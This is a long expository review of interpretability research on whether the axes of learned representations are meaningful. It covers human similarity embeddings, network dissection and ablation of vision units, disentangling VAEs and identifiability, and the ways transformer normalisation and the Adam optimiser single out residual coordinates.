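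Hebart and colleagues' second task is more demanding because participants had to extend each dimension to objects they had not seen as examples. They saw pictures that scored high and low on a dimension, without a name for it, and rated other objects along the same scale. Similarities calculated from these ratings predicted how similar people judged pairs of objects to be. But if people could rate objects equally well along random mixtures of the dimensions, a full set of those ratings would predict similarity just as well. The result therefore supports the axes only to the extent that people would find mixtures harder to rate, and having a second group rate objects along mixtures could show whether they do.

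Riesenhuber also reports that 6 to 11 dimensions per object, different ones for different objects, are enough to reach 95–99% of the model's performance. A rotation would destroy this property by spreading each object over most of the dimensions. The L1 penalty encourages the model to use few dimensions per object, but it couldn't have achieved this with so little loss of accuracy if predicting the judgements required many.

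### Why the number keeps changing

The number of dimensions rose from 49 to 66 when Hebart's group enlarged the dataset to about 4.7 million judgements for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. From subsets of the original data, they had forecast about 66.5 dimensions for a dataset of this size and a ceiling of about 67.5.

*VICE* (variational interpretable concept embeddings), a later method by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, replaces the L1 penalty with a prior distribution for each coordinate that combines a narrow spike at zero with a wide bell curve. It estimates how uncertain each coordinate is and discards a dimension if fewer than five objects have a value reliably above zero on it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024)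 applied VICE to the 4.7 million judgements and obtained 68 dimensions.

The close agreement between 66 and 68 suggests that the exact form of the sparsity assumption matters less than the amount of data. With more judgements, a weak property improves the fit enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty, so the model keeps a separate dimension for it. The accuracy of SPoSE's predictions had already levelled off at 1.46 million judgements, while the number of dimensions was still rising. The counts of 49 and 66 therefore reflect how finely a particular dataset lets researchers divide up a particular set of objects, not the number of dimensions in the human mind.

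The number of dimensions also depends on the stimuli. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports only 36 dimensions for 600 photographs of materials, although it used 1.8 million judgements, more than the study that found the original 49 dimensions.

The settings matter more with small datasets. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the five best VICE models had between five and nine dimensions. The similarity tables of the other four correlated at 0.92 on average with that of the best model. The paper presents this as evidence that the dimensions kept their meaning, but two models can have identical similarity tables and different dimensions, so the dimensions themselves need to be compared directly.

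Choosing the number of dimensions by prediction can make models with too many dimensions look better than they should, because the entries of a similarity table depend on one another. If A resembles B and B resembles C, we already know something about how similar A and C are. Once researchers have fitted enough entries, the ones they set aside no longer provide a real test. SRF avoids this problem by fitting only a sparse subset of the entries while it chooses the number. In simulations with known dimensions, it found the right number more accurately than two standard methods did.

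Mahner, Lam and colleagues add that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look semantically coherent. Naming is therefore an even weaker test, because people may agree on a label for a dimension that would not appear in another sample of judgements. SRF's own dimensions were stable across 30 random starts, with a reliability above 0.82 in every dataset, but this again tests only whether the optimiser reaches similar solutions from the same data, not whether new judgements would produce the same dimensions.

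### Properties that are never absent

Non-negativity and sparsity suit properties that most objects lack, such as being food or being red, because zero naturally represents not having the property. These constraints suit size much less well, because every object has a size. If a column measures largeness, two small objects both score near zero on it, so their smallness adds nothing to their similarity. To capture it, the model needs another column for smallness, which splits size across two columns.

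The constraints can also turn the axes away from the properties people use. Suppose people judged the similarity of the 16 rectangles from the earlier section by the dot product of width and height, each measured from 1 to 4. The coordinates of all the rectangles add up to 80. Turning the axes by 14 degrees in either direction reduces the sum to 77.6 and keeps every coordinate non-negative. The axes can turn no further, because either the widest, flattest rectangle or the tallest, narrowest one has then reached zero on one axis. An L1 penalty would therefore lead to one of these two orientations. Width and height have the highest penalty of all the permitted orientations, because no rectangle has zero width or zero height.

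The real data probably contain many nearly pure items for dimensions such as food or animals, and these items should fix those axes. The axes are more doubtful for dimensions on which almost every object has some value. Differences between people could provide a check that doesn't depend on sparsity. INDSCAL assumes that people differ in how much they stretch each axis. If some people care more about colour than others, and their judgements differ by a stretch along SPoSE's colour columns, that would support the colour axes.

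### A neural network as a participant

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the same task to compare people with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the activity of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they calculated the dot product of the activity for each pair of pictures and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. They then fitted VICE to these choices just as they had to the human ones.

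The network's choices gave 70 dimensions, which accounted for 84% of the variation in similarity between pictures. Twelve people gave them labels such as "food-related", "round" and "green". Two experts, who did not know whether a dimension came from people or the network, judged whether each was mainly visual, mainly semantic or mixed. They found only 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the 70 network dimensions unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

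Closer tests also seemed to support the labels. Heat maps of the image regions that drove a dimension matched its label, as did images generated to score as high as possible on it. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effect.

Comparing the two sets of dimensions revealed differences that these tests had missed. The human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with its closest network counterpart, the highest correlation was 0.80 and the rest were progressively lower. Even well-matched dimensions could differ in meaning. The network's "animal" dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages, mesh and non-animal natural objects. Its "string" dimension included thin, curvy things that weren't string-like. People and the network also often picked the same odd one out using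 different dimensions.

A label can thus fit the highest-scoring objects in a column without fitting the column as a whole. The picture generator made this problem worse because it searched for extreme examples, which are the most likely to fit the label. A much better test of a label is to look for objects that should score high but don't, and for objects that score high but shouldn't.

Each of the 70 dimensions is approximately a weighted sum of all 4,096 units in the VGG-16 layer, not a single unit, and the sum accounts for more than 75% of the dimension's variance. Because the network's choices came from dot products, any rotation of the layer's axes would have produced the same 20 million choices and the same 70 dimensions. The method can find meaningful directions in a network's activity, but researchers have to examine individual units to learn whether those have meanings.

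## Units and separated factors in vision networks, 2013 to 2021

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched images that a vision network had not seen in training for those that scored highest on a single unit, then for those that scored highest on a random mixture of the layer's units. Eight years later, in a similar comparison, Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random mixtures of BERT's columns.

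Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The digits that most strongly activated one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for units and for random directions also seemed to share features. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds most of the semantic information.

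This was weak evidence against the units, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye, without counting anything. Random directions could still be much worse than units in ways the top images don't reveal. They also noted that such images do not explain how a layer responds to other inputs.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score. They tested the convolutional layers of several networks. A unit in such a layer applies one filter at every position in an image, so its response is a map of the image. The method has four steps:

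1. Collect images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and their parts. Most of the labels outline the concept pixel by pixel.
2. For each unit, find the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, and mark the regions above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that lies in both the marked regions and the concept's outlines by the area that lies in either. This is the *intersection over union*.
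4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The cut-off is lenient, because if the marked regions and the concept cover equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of their area to score 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people had found interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

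The main experiment used the 256 units of that layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the layer's activity and repeated the count on the 256 new coordinates. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also applied partial rotations, Q^α with α between 0 and 1, and the number fell as α increased.

The rotated layer contains exactly the same information, since the next layer can undo the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above from scratch, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify images about equally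 well with far fewer interpretable units.

The same work helps to explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked so consistent that someone who saw only those images would have judged the direction as good as a unit, but it matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. The choice of layer may also matter, because Szegedy and colleagues were writing about a network's last feature layer, while Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer. AlexNet has two fully connected hidden layers above its convolutional ones, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that units there tend to respond to several different concepts, including one unit that seemed to combine yellow dogs with bathtubs.

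The rotation experiment is much stronger evidence than the rows of images because it measures units and random directions in the same way. It shows that this layer's native basis, the axes defined by its individual units, is special. It doesn't show that units are the best directions available, because it compares them only with random ones. The count also misses any concept that nobody labelled.

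Later work tested both points. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended the method to networks that generate images, and found units for concepts, such as trees, that nobody had taught the networks. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better directions in an early layer of another vision network. They clustered similar patterns of activity and used the cluster centres as directions. The top five images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single units did. This measure again uses only the top images, and clustering favours directions whose top images are alike. Still, units could be more interpretable than random directions and less interpretable than carefully chosen ones.

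An elementwise nonlinearity can make the native basis special, but how well the units line up with concepts also depends on training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. The task matters too, since a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

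### Matching units across training runs

Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors when they retrained AlexNet from different random starting points, but similar totals don't mean that the same units reappeared. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already compared individual units in *Convergent Learning*. They trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet four times from different random starts and recorded every unit's responses to the validation images. For each unit, they then found the unit in another network whose responses correlated most strongly with its own.

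| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other networks, especially in the first layer, while others had none. The four networks had almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, so the differences between their units hardly affected performance. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and got similar results.

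A unit without a counterpart might still correspond to a mixture of a few units in the other network. For example, one network could use six units to cover the variation among faces while another uses five. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from all the units in the other network, with an L1 penalty on the weights. An average of 4.7 units gave fairly good predictions in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them. In the three higher layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and they could not explain why.

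The higher layers, where most object detectors appear, are therefore the least settled. Part of the explanation may be that two units can both pass as dog detectors, especially with a cut-off of 0.04, and still respond quite differently to most images. An axis can then be interpretable without recurring in the strict sense. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared groups of units and found that convolutional layers trained from different starting points were less alike than expected, which casts doubt on the shared subspaces too.

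To tell whether the axes recur more than chance would predict, we would also need to know how well randomly rotated units match, the baseline Gurnee and colleagues later used for GPT-2. Researchers have since run such rotation tests on vision networks, using one-to-one and soft matching.

### Removing selective units

A unit that people can name might still do little for the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting units to zero, one at a time, and measuring how much the network's errors increased. They scored each unit's *class selectivity* as

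(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues found that in a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from removing it. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels depended more on single directions than networks trained on correct labels. Batch normalisation made units less selective, which is consistent with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that networks trained with it had fewer detectors. Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks may not need selective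 units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show what a specialised unit does. They took an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

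A unit's selectivity did predict how much removing it damaged the worst-affected class. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so a comparison with random directions is needed. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated it back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit. The native basis was therefore special in how the network used it, as well as in how its units matched labelled concepts.

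Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. If several units do the same job, removing one may also have little effect, even if the job is important. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network for CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In a larger network trained on harder images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

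Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated the selective directions away from the units, and found that selectivity had fallen in other directions too. Their result shows that a network can do without class-selective units, but not that the units of an ordinarily trained network are meaningless. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter in the first passes through the training data, which experiments on finished networks would miss. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of meaning, because a unit that detects beds can be useful for recognizing bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels without being very selective for any one of them.

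### Autoencoders with one factor per coordinate

Other researchers tried to train networks in which each coordinate would hold one *factor of variation*, such as an object's size or colour. They called this a *disentangled* representation. Most used *variational autoencoders* (VAEs). An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list.

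In a VAE the encoder gives two numbers for each coordinate j, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The decoder receives a random draw zⱼ from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, so it has to work with noisy coordinates. Training minimises, on average over images and draws,

|x − Dec(z)|² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero if μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate is noise and carries no information about the image. A precise coordinate makes the second term larger. For example, one with μⱼ = 1 and σⱼ = 0.1 adds 2.3 before multiplying by β. The network therefore uses a coordinate only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

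Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the *β-VAE* in 2017. It usually has a larger β than the ordinary VAE, where β = 1, and so penalizes precision more heavily. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) compares the two on pictures of a blob that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two, one for each. The penalty on precision does not by itself explain why the axes are horizontal and vertical rather than diagonal.

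### How independent noise chooses the axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found an explanation in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, and the decoder can undo any rotation of the coordinates, so the ideal VAE objective has the same value for every rotation. But the usual implementation draws the noise independently for each coordinate, which means that the encoder's distribution, called the *posterior*, has a diagonal covariance matrix. If the noise has different sizes on two axes, it would no longer be independent across coordinates after most rotations. The diagonal form, probably chosen for convenience, therefore breaks the rotational symmetry.

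Their example has a decoder that turns two coordinates into three output values: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x disturbs the output much more than noise in y. The average squared error is

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

The second term of the VAE objective limits the total precision, which here means fixing the product σₓ²σᵧ². If the product is 1, the error is smallest with little noise on x and more on y, and its value is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates affect the output strongly, and the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ². The rotated code contains the same information, but its smallest possible error is 52.4, more than twice as large.

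The error in this example is lowest, at 23.2, when the axes are turned about 5 degrees from their original position, because the two coordinates then change the output in exactly perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified objective. They showed that, near each image, the best axes are those along which the decoder changes the output in perpendicular directions. Principal components have the same property. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) shows that the same approximation also leads ordinary factor analysis to the principal axes, although its likelihood is the same at every rotation.

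If the diagonal form is responsible, a β-VAE that allows correlated noise should lose its preferred axes. Rolínek and colleagues built one. They scored how far each factor was confined to a single coordinate, with 1 as the best score:

| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, simple drawn shapes | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Points in a square, linear transformation | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
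| Points in a square, nonlinear transformation | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Allowing correlated noise removed the advantage on all three datasets. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because only the form of the noise changed.

But whether axes chosen by variance match the true factors depends on how the factors affect the images. If two factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the noise does not distinguish the factors' axes from the diagonals between them, just as classical scaling could not determine the orientation of the four points A to D.

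Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that the match between coordinates and factors can be fragile. They trained several β-VAEs on the same images and picked the runs that separated the factors best and worst. They then trained another network to make small changes to the images that kept the factors the same but lowered the loss for the worse solution and raised it for the better one.

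The measure was the *mutual information gap*. For each factor, it takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about that factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the total information in the factor. The score is the average over factors. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, changes designed to mislead a VAE lowered the β-VAE's average score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder. Random noise of the same size did not lower the score, which was 0.66. The drop shows that good scores on the original images depended on a helpful match between the factors and the local variance. It doesn't show that the method fails on natural images, which are unlikely to contain such changes.

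### Why the images alone are not enough

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If independent factors generate the images, there is always another set of independent factors, with the same distribution, that generates exactly the same collection of images. Each factor in this second set mixes all the original ones, so a representation that separates one set must therefore mix the other.

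For standard Gaussian factors, a rotation that mixes them all is enough, because their cloud is round. For other distributions, the construction takes three steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, and each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate the Gaussian values so that every new one mixes all the old ones.
3. Convert the results back to percentiles, and then to values with the original distributions.

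For example, an object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation in the right direction changes both values to 0.71, and converting back to percentiles puts the object at the 76th percentile on both new factors. A flexible decoder can undo all three steps, so it can produce the same image from either pair of percentiles.

Comon's theorem on independent components avoids this problem because it allows only weighted sums of the sources, and the percentile steps are not weighted sums. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), even unlimited data would not help, and researchers had obtained similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a method may be biased toward certain solutions,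 as the VAE is, and that bias may happen to suit real images. But the bias then determines the axes, and the unlabelled images cannot confirm that they are the right ones.

Locatello and colleagues also ran a large comparison of methods. According to Zietlow and colleagues, the results cast doubt on how much the choice of architecture matters compared with the settings and the variation between restarts. In Zietlow and colleagues' own figures for ten runs on Shapes3D, the β-VAE's score of 0.60 had a standard deviation of 0.31, almost as large as its lead over FactorVAE, a competing method that scored 0.27. A researcher cannot use this score to pick the best run, because calculating it requires knowing the true factors.

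The theorem also leaves open why size and brightness should count as the true factors, when their mixtures generate the same images. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, propose looking at transformations in the world, such as moving or recolouring an object, that change some properties and leave others alone. This requires information that a set of unrelated images doesn't provide, such as what happens when an object moves. A factor may also have more than one coordinate under this approach. For example, an object that turns through a full circle returns to its starting orientation, so a single number for its angle must jump somewhere, while two coordinates can trace a circle without a jump.

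### Conditions that fix the axes

The impossibility theorem assumes that all the images come from one unlabelled pool. Labelling each image with the condition in which it arose, such as the time of recording, can remove the ambiguity. Zietlow and colleagues credit Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen (2020) with using such labels to identify the factors in a VAE. This requires the factors to be independent within each condition.

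This works for the same reason as INDSCAL, with conditions in place of people and variances in place of weights. Suppose size and brightness are independent Gaussians with variances of 4 and 1 in one condition, and 1 and 4 in another. If the conditions are equally common, both variances are 2.5 in the pooled data, and any rotation leaves the covariances unchanged. But only the original axes are uncorrelated in both conditions. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, the new coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 in one condition and −0.6 in the other.

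The INDSCAL proof applies directly to factors mixed by weighted sums. The axes are fixed if, for every pair of factors, the two variances change by different proportions between conditions. A neural network can also mix factors nonlinearly, and that case needs a further argument. Suppose there are n Gaussian factors s₁ to sₙ with mean zero, and a smooth, invertible decoder that is the same in every condition. Suppose a second set of such factors, t₁ to tₙ, fits equally well with its own decoder.

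1. An image's log-probability is the sum of a part that depends on the factors' variances and a part that depends on how the decoder stretches space. Only the first part changes with the condition.
2. Subtracting the log-probability in a reference condition therefore removes the decoder. What remains is a weighted sum of squares plus a constant. The weights depend on how much each factor's inverse variance differs from its value in the reference condition.
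3. The two solutions must agree on this difference in every condition. If n further conditions give n equations that are not redundant, we can solve them to get sᵢ² = Σₖ cᵢₖtₖ² + dᵢ for each factor, where the c's and d's are constants.
4. The left side is never negative but does reach zero, so no cᵢₖ can be negative and dᵢ must be zero. Then sᵢ is zero only where every tₖ with a positive cᵢₖ is zero.
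5. Setting sᵢ to zero restricts only one of the n dimensions, so only one tₖ can have a positive cᵢₖ. Each original factor is therefore a rival factor with a different scale and possibly the opposite sign.

Unlike linear independent component analysis, this method works even when all the factors are Gaussian. But it has the same weakness as INDSCAL. If lighting conditions change the variances of two mixtures of size and brightness that are independent in every condition, the method will recover those mixtures instead of size and brightness. If a condition changes how factors turn into images, the decoder no longer cancels in step 2.

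A proof that the best solution is unique also doesn't guarantee that a trained network finds it for the reason given in the proof. The identification proof for SlowVAE, a type of VAE, relies on factors changing only occasionally over time. SlowVAE's score fell from 0.53 on the original Shapes3D images to 0.13 on Zietlow and colleagues' altered ones, which suggests that it had relied more on local variance than on time. Permutation contrastive learning, which uses dependence over time without a VAE, scored 0.44 and 0.47 on the same two sets.

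## Which coordinates a transformer singles out

The axes of a VAE depend partly on an implementation detail, because the model draws noise separately for each coordinate. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no such noise, but some of their operations also act on one coordinate at a time, and we can work out which coordinates these operations affect.

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, x. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the equations for Llama, a widely used family of models. Each block computes something from x and adds the result to it:

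x ← x + F(norm(x))

The running list x is the *residual stream*. The function "norm" rescales it before each block. F alternates between attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. In its simplest form, the MLP is

h = σ(norm(x)W_in),  F = hW_out

where W_in and W_out are tables of weights and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of h are the *MLP neurons*. There are usually three or four times as many of them as there are residual coordinates.

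### MLP neurons

If σ did nothing, we could rotate the neurons freely by replacing W_in with W_inQ and W_out with QᵀW_out. The σ in a real model prevents this, as point D showed for ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Rotating the inputs (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71). No change to W_out can make up for a general rotation of the inputs to ReLU. We can still reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the model's output, but we can't reverse a neuron's sign. Each neuron in Llama instead multiplies a nonlinear function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. We can reverse the signs of the second sum and the output weights without changing the model's output, but a general rotation still changes it.

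W_out can undo any rotation applied to the activity h after it is computed, just as the layers above could undo the rotations of AlexNet in the dissection experiments. So the neurons' axes are special because of how the network computes h, not because of how later layers use it.

The architecture therefore privileges these axes, but that does not make them interpretable. An untrained network with random weights has the same privileged axes. A layer may also store more features than it has neurons, in which case the features cannot each have their own axis.

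### Do activations line up with the privileged axes?

George Bird developed *The Spotlight Resonance Method* to test whether training makes use of the axes that an activation function privileges. The method works as follows:

1. Choose two of the privileged axes, and point a narrow cone along one of them.
2. Turn the cone through a full circle in the plane of the two axes.
3. At each angle, record the share of the layer's activation vectors that fall inside the cone.
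4. Repeat this for the other pairs of axes.

If the vectors cluster around the axes, the share rises each time the cone passes one. If they have no preference, it stays level.

Bird applied the method to small autoencoders for handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. Bird trained them without normalisation, using gradient descent with momentum, which does not depend on the axes. The measured layer had no activation function just before it, so clipping could not have produced the clusters directly. The peaks appeared only after training. In some planes they contained about 90% of the data, while other planes had almost none. Bird repeated the test with random axes and with the ordinary one-per-unit axes as controls, and neither gave a clear signal.

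This is good evidence that an activation function can cause alignment, at least in small networks. With some activation functions, the activations avoided the axes instead of lying along them, which also departs from rotational symmetry. Bird also found axes that seemed to respond to sea and sky, to vehicles or to eyes, but picked them by hand and calls the evidence preliminary.

### Rotating the residual stream

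No elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on the residual stream. Every block reads it through one table of weights and writes to it through another, so neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for models that use RMSNorm, which divides x by its length and multiplies it by a constant. For any rotation Q:

1. Multiply the table of token embeddings, which supplies the first x, by Q on the right. The residual stream is now xQ.
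2. A rotation doesn't change the length of x, so norm(xQ) = norm(x)Q.
3. Replace every W_in, including the tables through which attention reads the stream, with QᵀW_in. Each block then receives norm(x)QQᵀW_in = norm(x)W_in, exactly as before.
4. Replace every W_out with W_outQ, and rotate any output biases in the same way, so that each block adds its old output in the new coordinates.
5. Multiply the final table, which turns the stream into predictions, by Qᵀ on the left.

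The new model makes the same predictions, but each of its residual coordinates is a mixture of the old ones. We can't tell from the models' inputs and outputs which version is the original.

In practice, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned *gain*, which depends on the axes. A linear layer always follows, so we can multiply the gains into that layer's weights before turning the coordinates. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and the result depends on whether we turn the vector before or after subtracting. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which a 45-degree turn takes to (1.41, 0). If we turn (3, 1) first, we get (1.41, 2.83), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.71, 0.71). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction singles out one direction, the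 one in which all coordinates are equal.

That direction isn't a coordinate axis, and we can also remove the model's dependence on it. Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the mean in advance by changing the embeddings and every W_out so that these write only lists with mean zero. This turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model, which we can then rotate freely.

Compression methods rely on this freedom. SliceGPT rotates the stream onto its principal components and deletes the smallest ones. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B, and the model kept 99% of its performance on tasks it was not specifically trained for. QuaRot (2024) rotates models before storing each of their numbers in 4 bits.

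### Residual coordinates that are not symmetric

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising because the architecture does not favour any residual axes, so one would expect the native coordinates of a trained model to look like those of a random rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of 131,072 tokens.

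Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which doesn't require a cut-off. They calculated it across the 1,280 coordinates of each token and averaged over tokens, whereas ICA uses the kurtosis of one column across items. If features lie in random directions, each feature's contributions to the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be 3. It was far above 3 in the native coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activity.

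A high kurtosis is therefore clear evidence of special axes, but it may come from very few of them. In a list of 1,280 Gaussian numbers with variance 1, changing one entry to 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. Kurtosis also depends on the size of the model, since a list dominated by one entry has a kurtosis close to the number of entries.

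Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm. They trained a model without the mean subtraction and with one gain shared by all coordinates, which makes the normalisation independent of the axes. This model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

Their next suspect was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the finished single-gain model, its error changed by far less than it does between training runs. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as the ordinary model:

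| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Different rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The large values appeared in the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, not in those of the stream, and only when many layers shared the same coordinates. This suggested that the training algorithm, which works on the stored weights, caused them.

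### How Adam depends on the axes

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and a running average v of g². It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with consistently large gradients.

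Suppose two weights have the gradient (4, 1). If we leave out the minus sign and η, plain gradient descent moves them by (4, 1). Adam's first step, with its standard correction for starting the averages at zero, moves them by (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54) and Adam again moves by (1, 1). Turning this step back gives (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Changing only the axes has changed Adam's step, though it would not have changed the step gradient descent takes.

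Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring of the gradient. Squaring each entry commutes with reordering the axes and reversing their signs, but not with other rotations. Singh also tested this in attention, where the scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both together leaves the scores unchanged. Two copies of a model that differed only by such rotations stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%.

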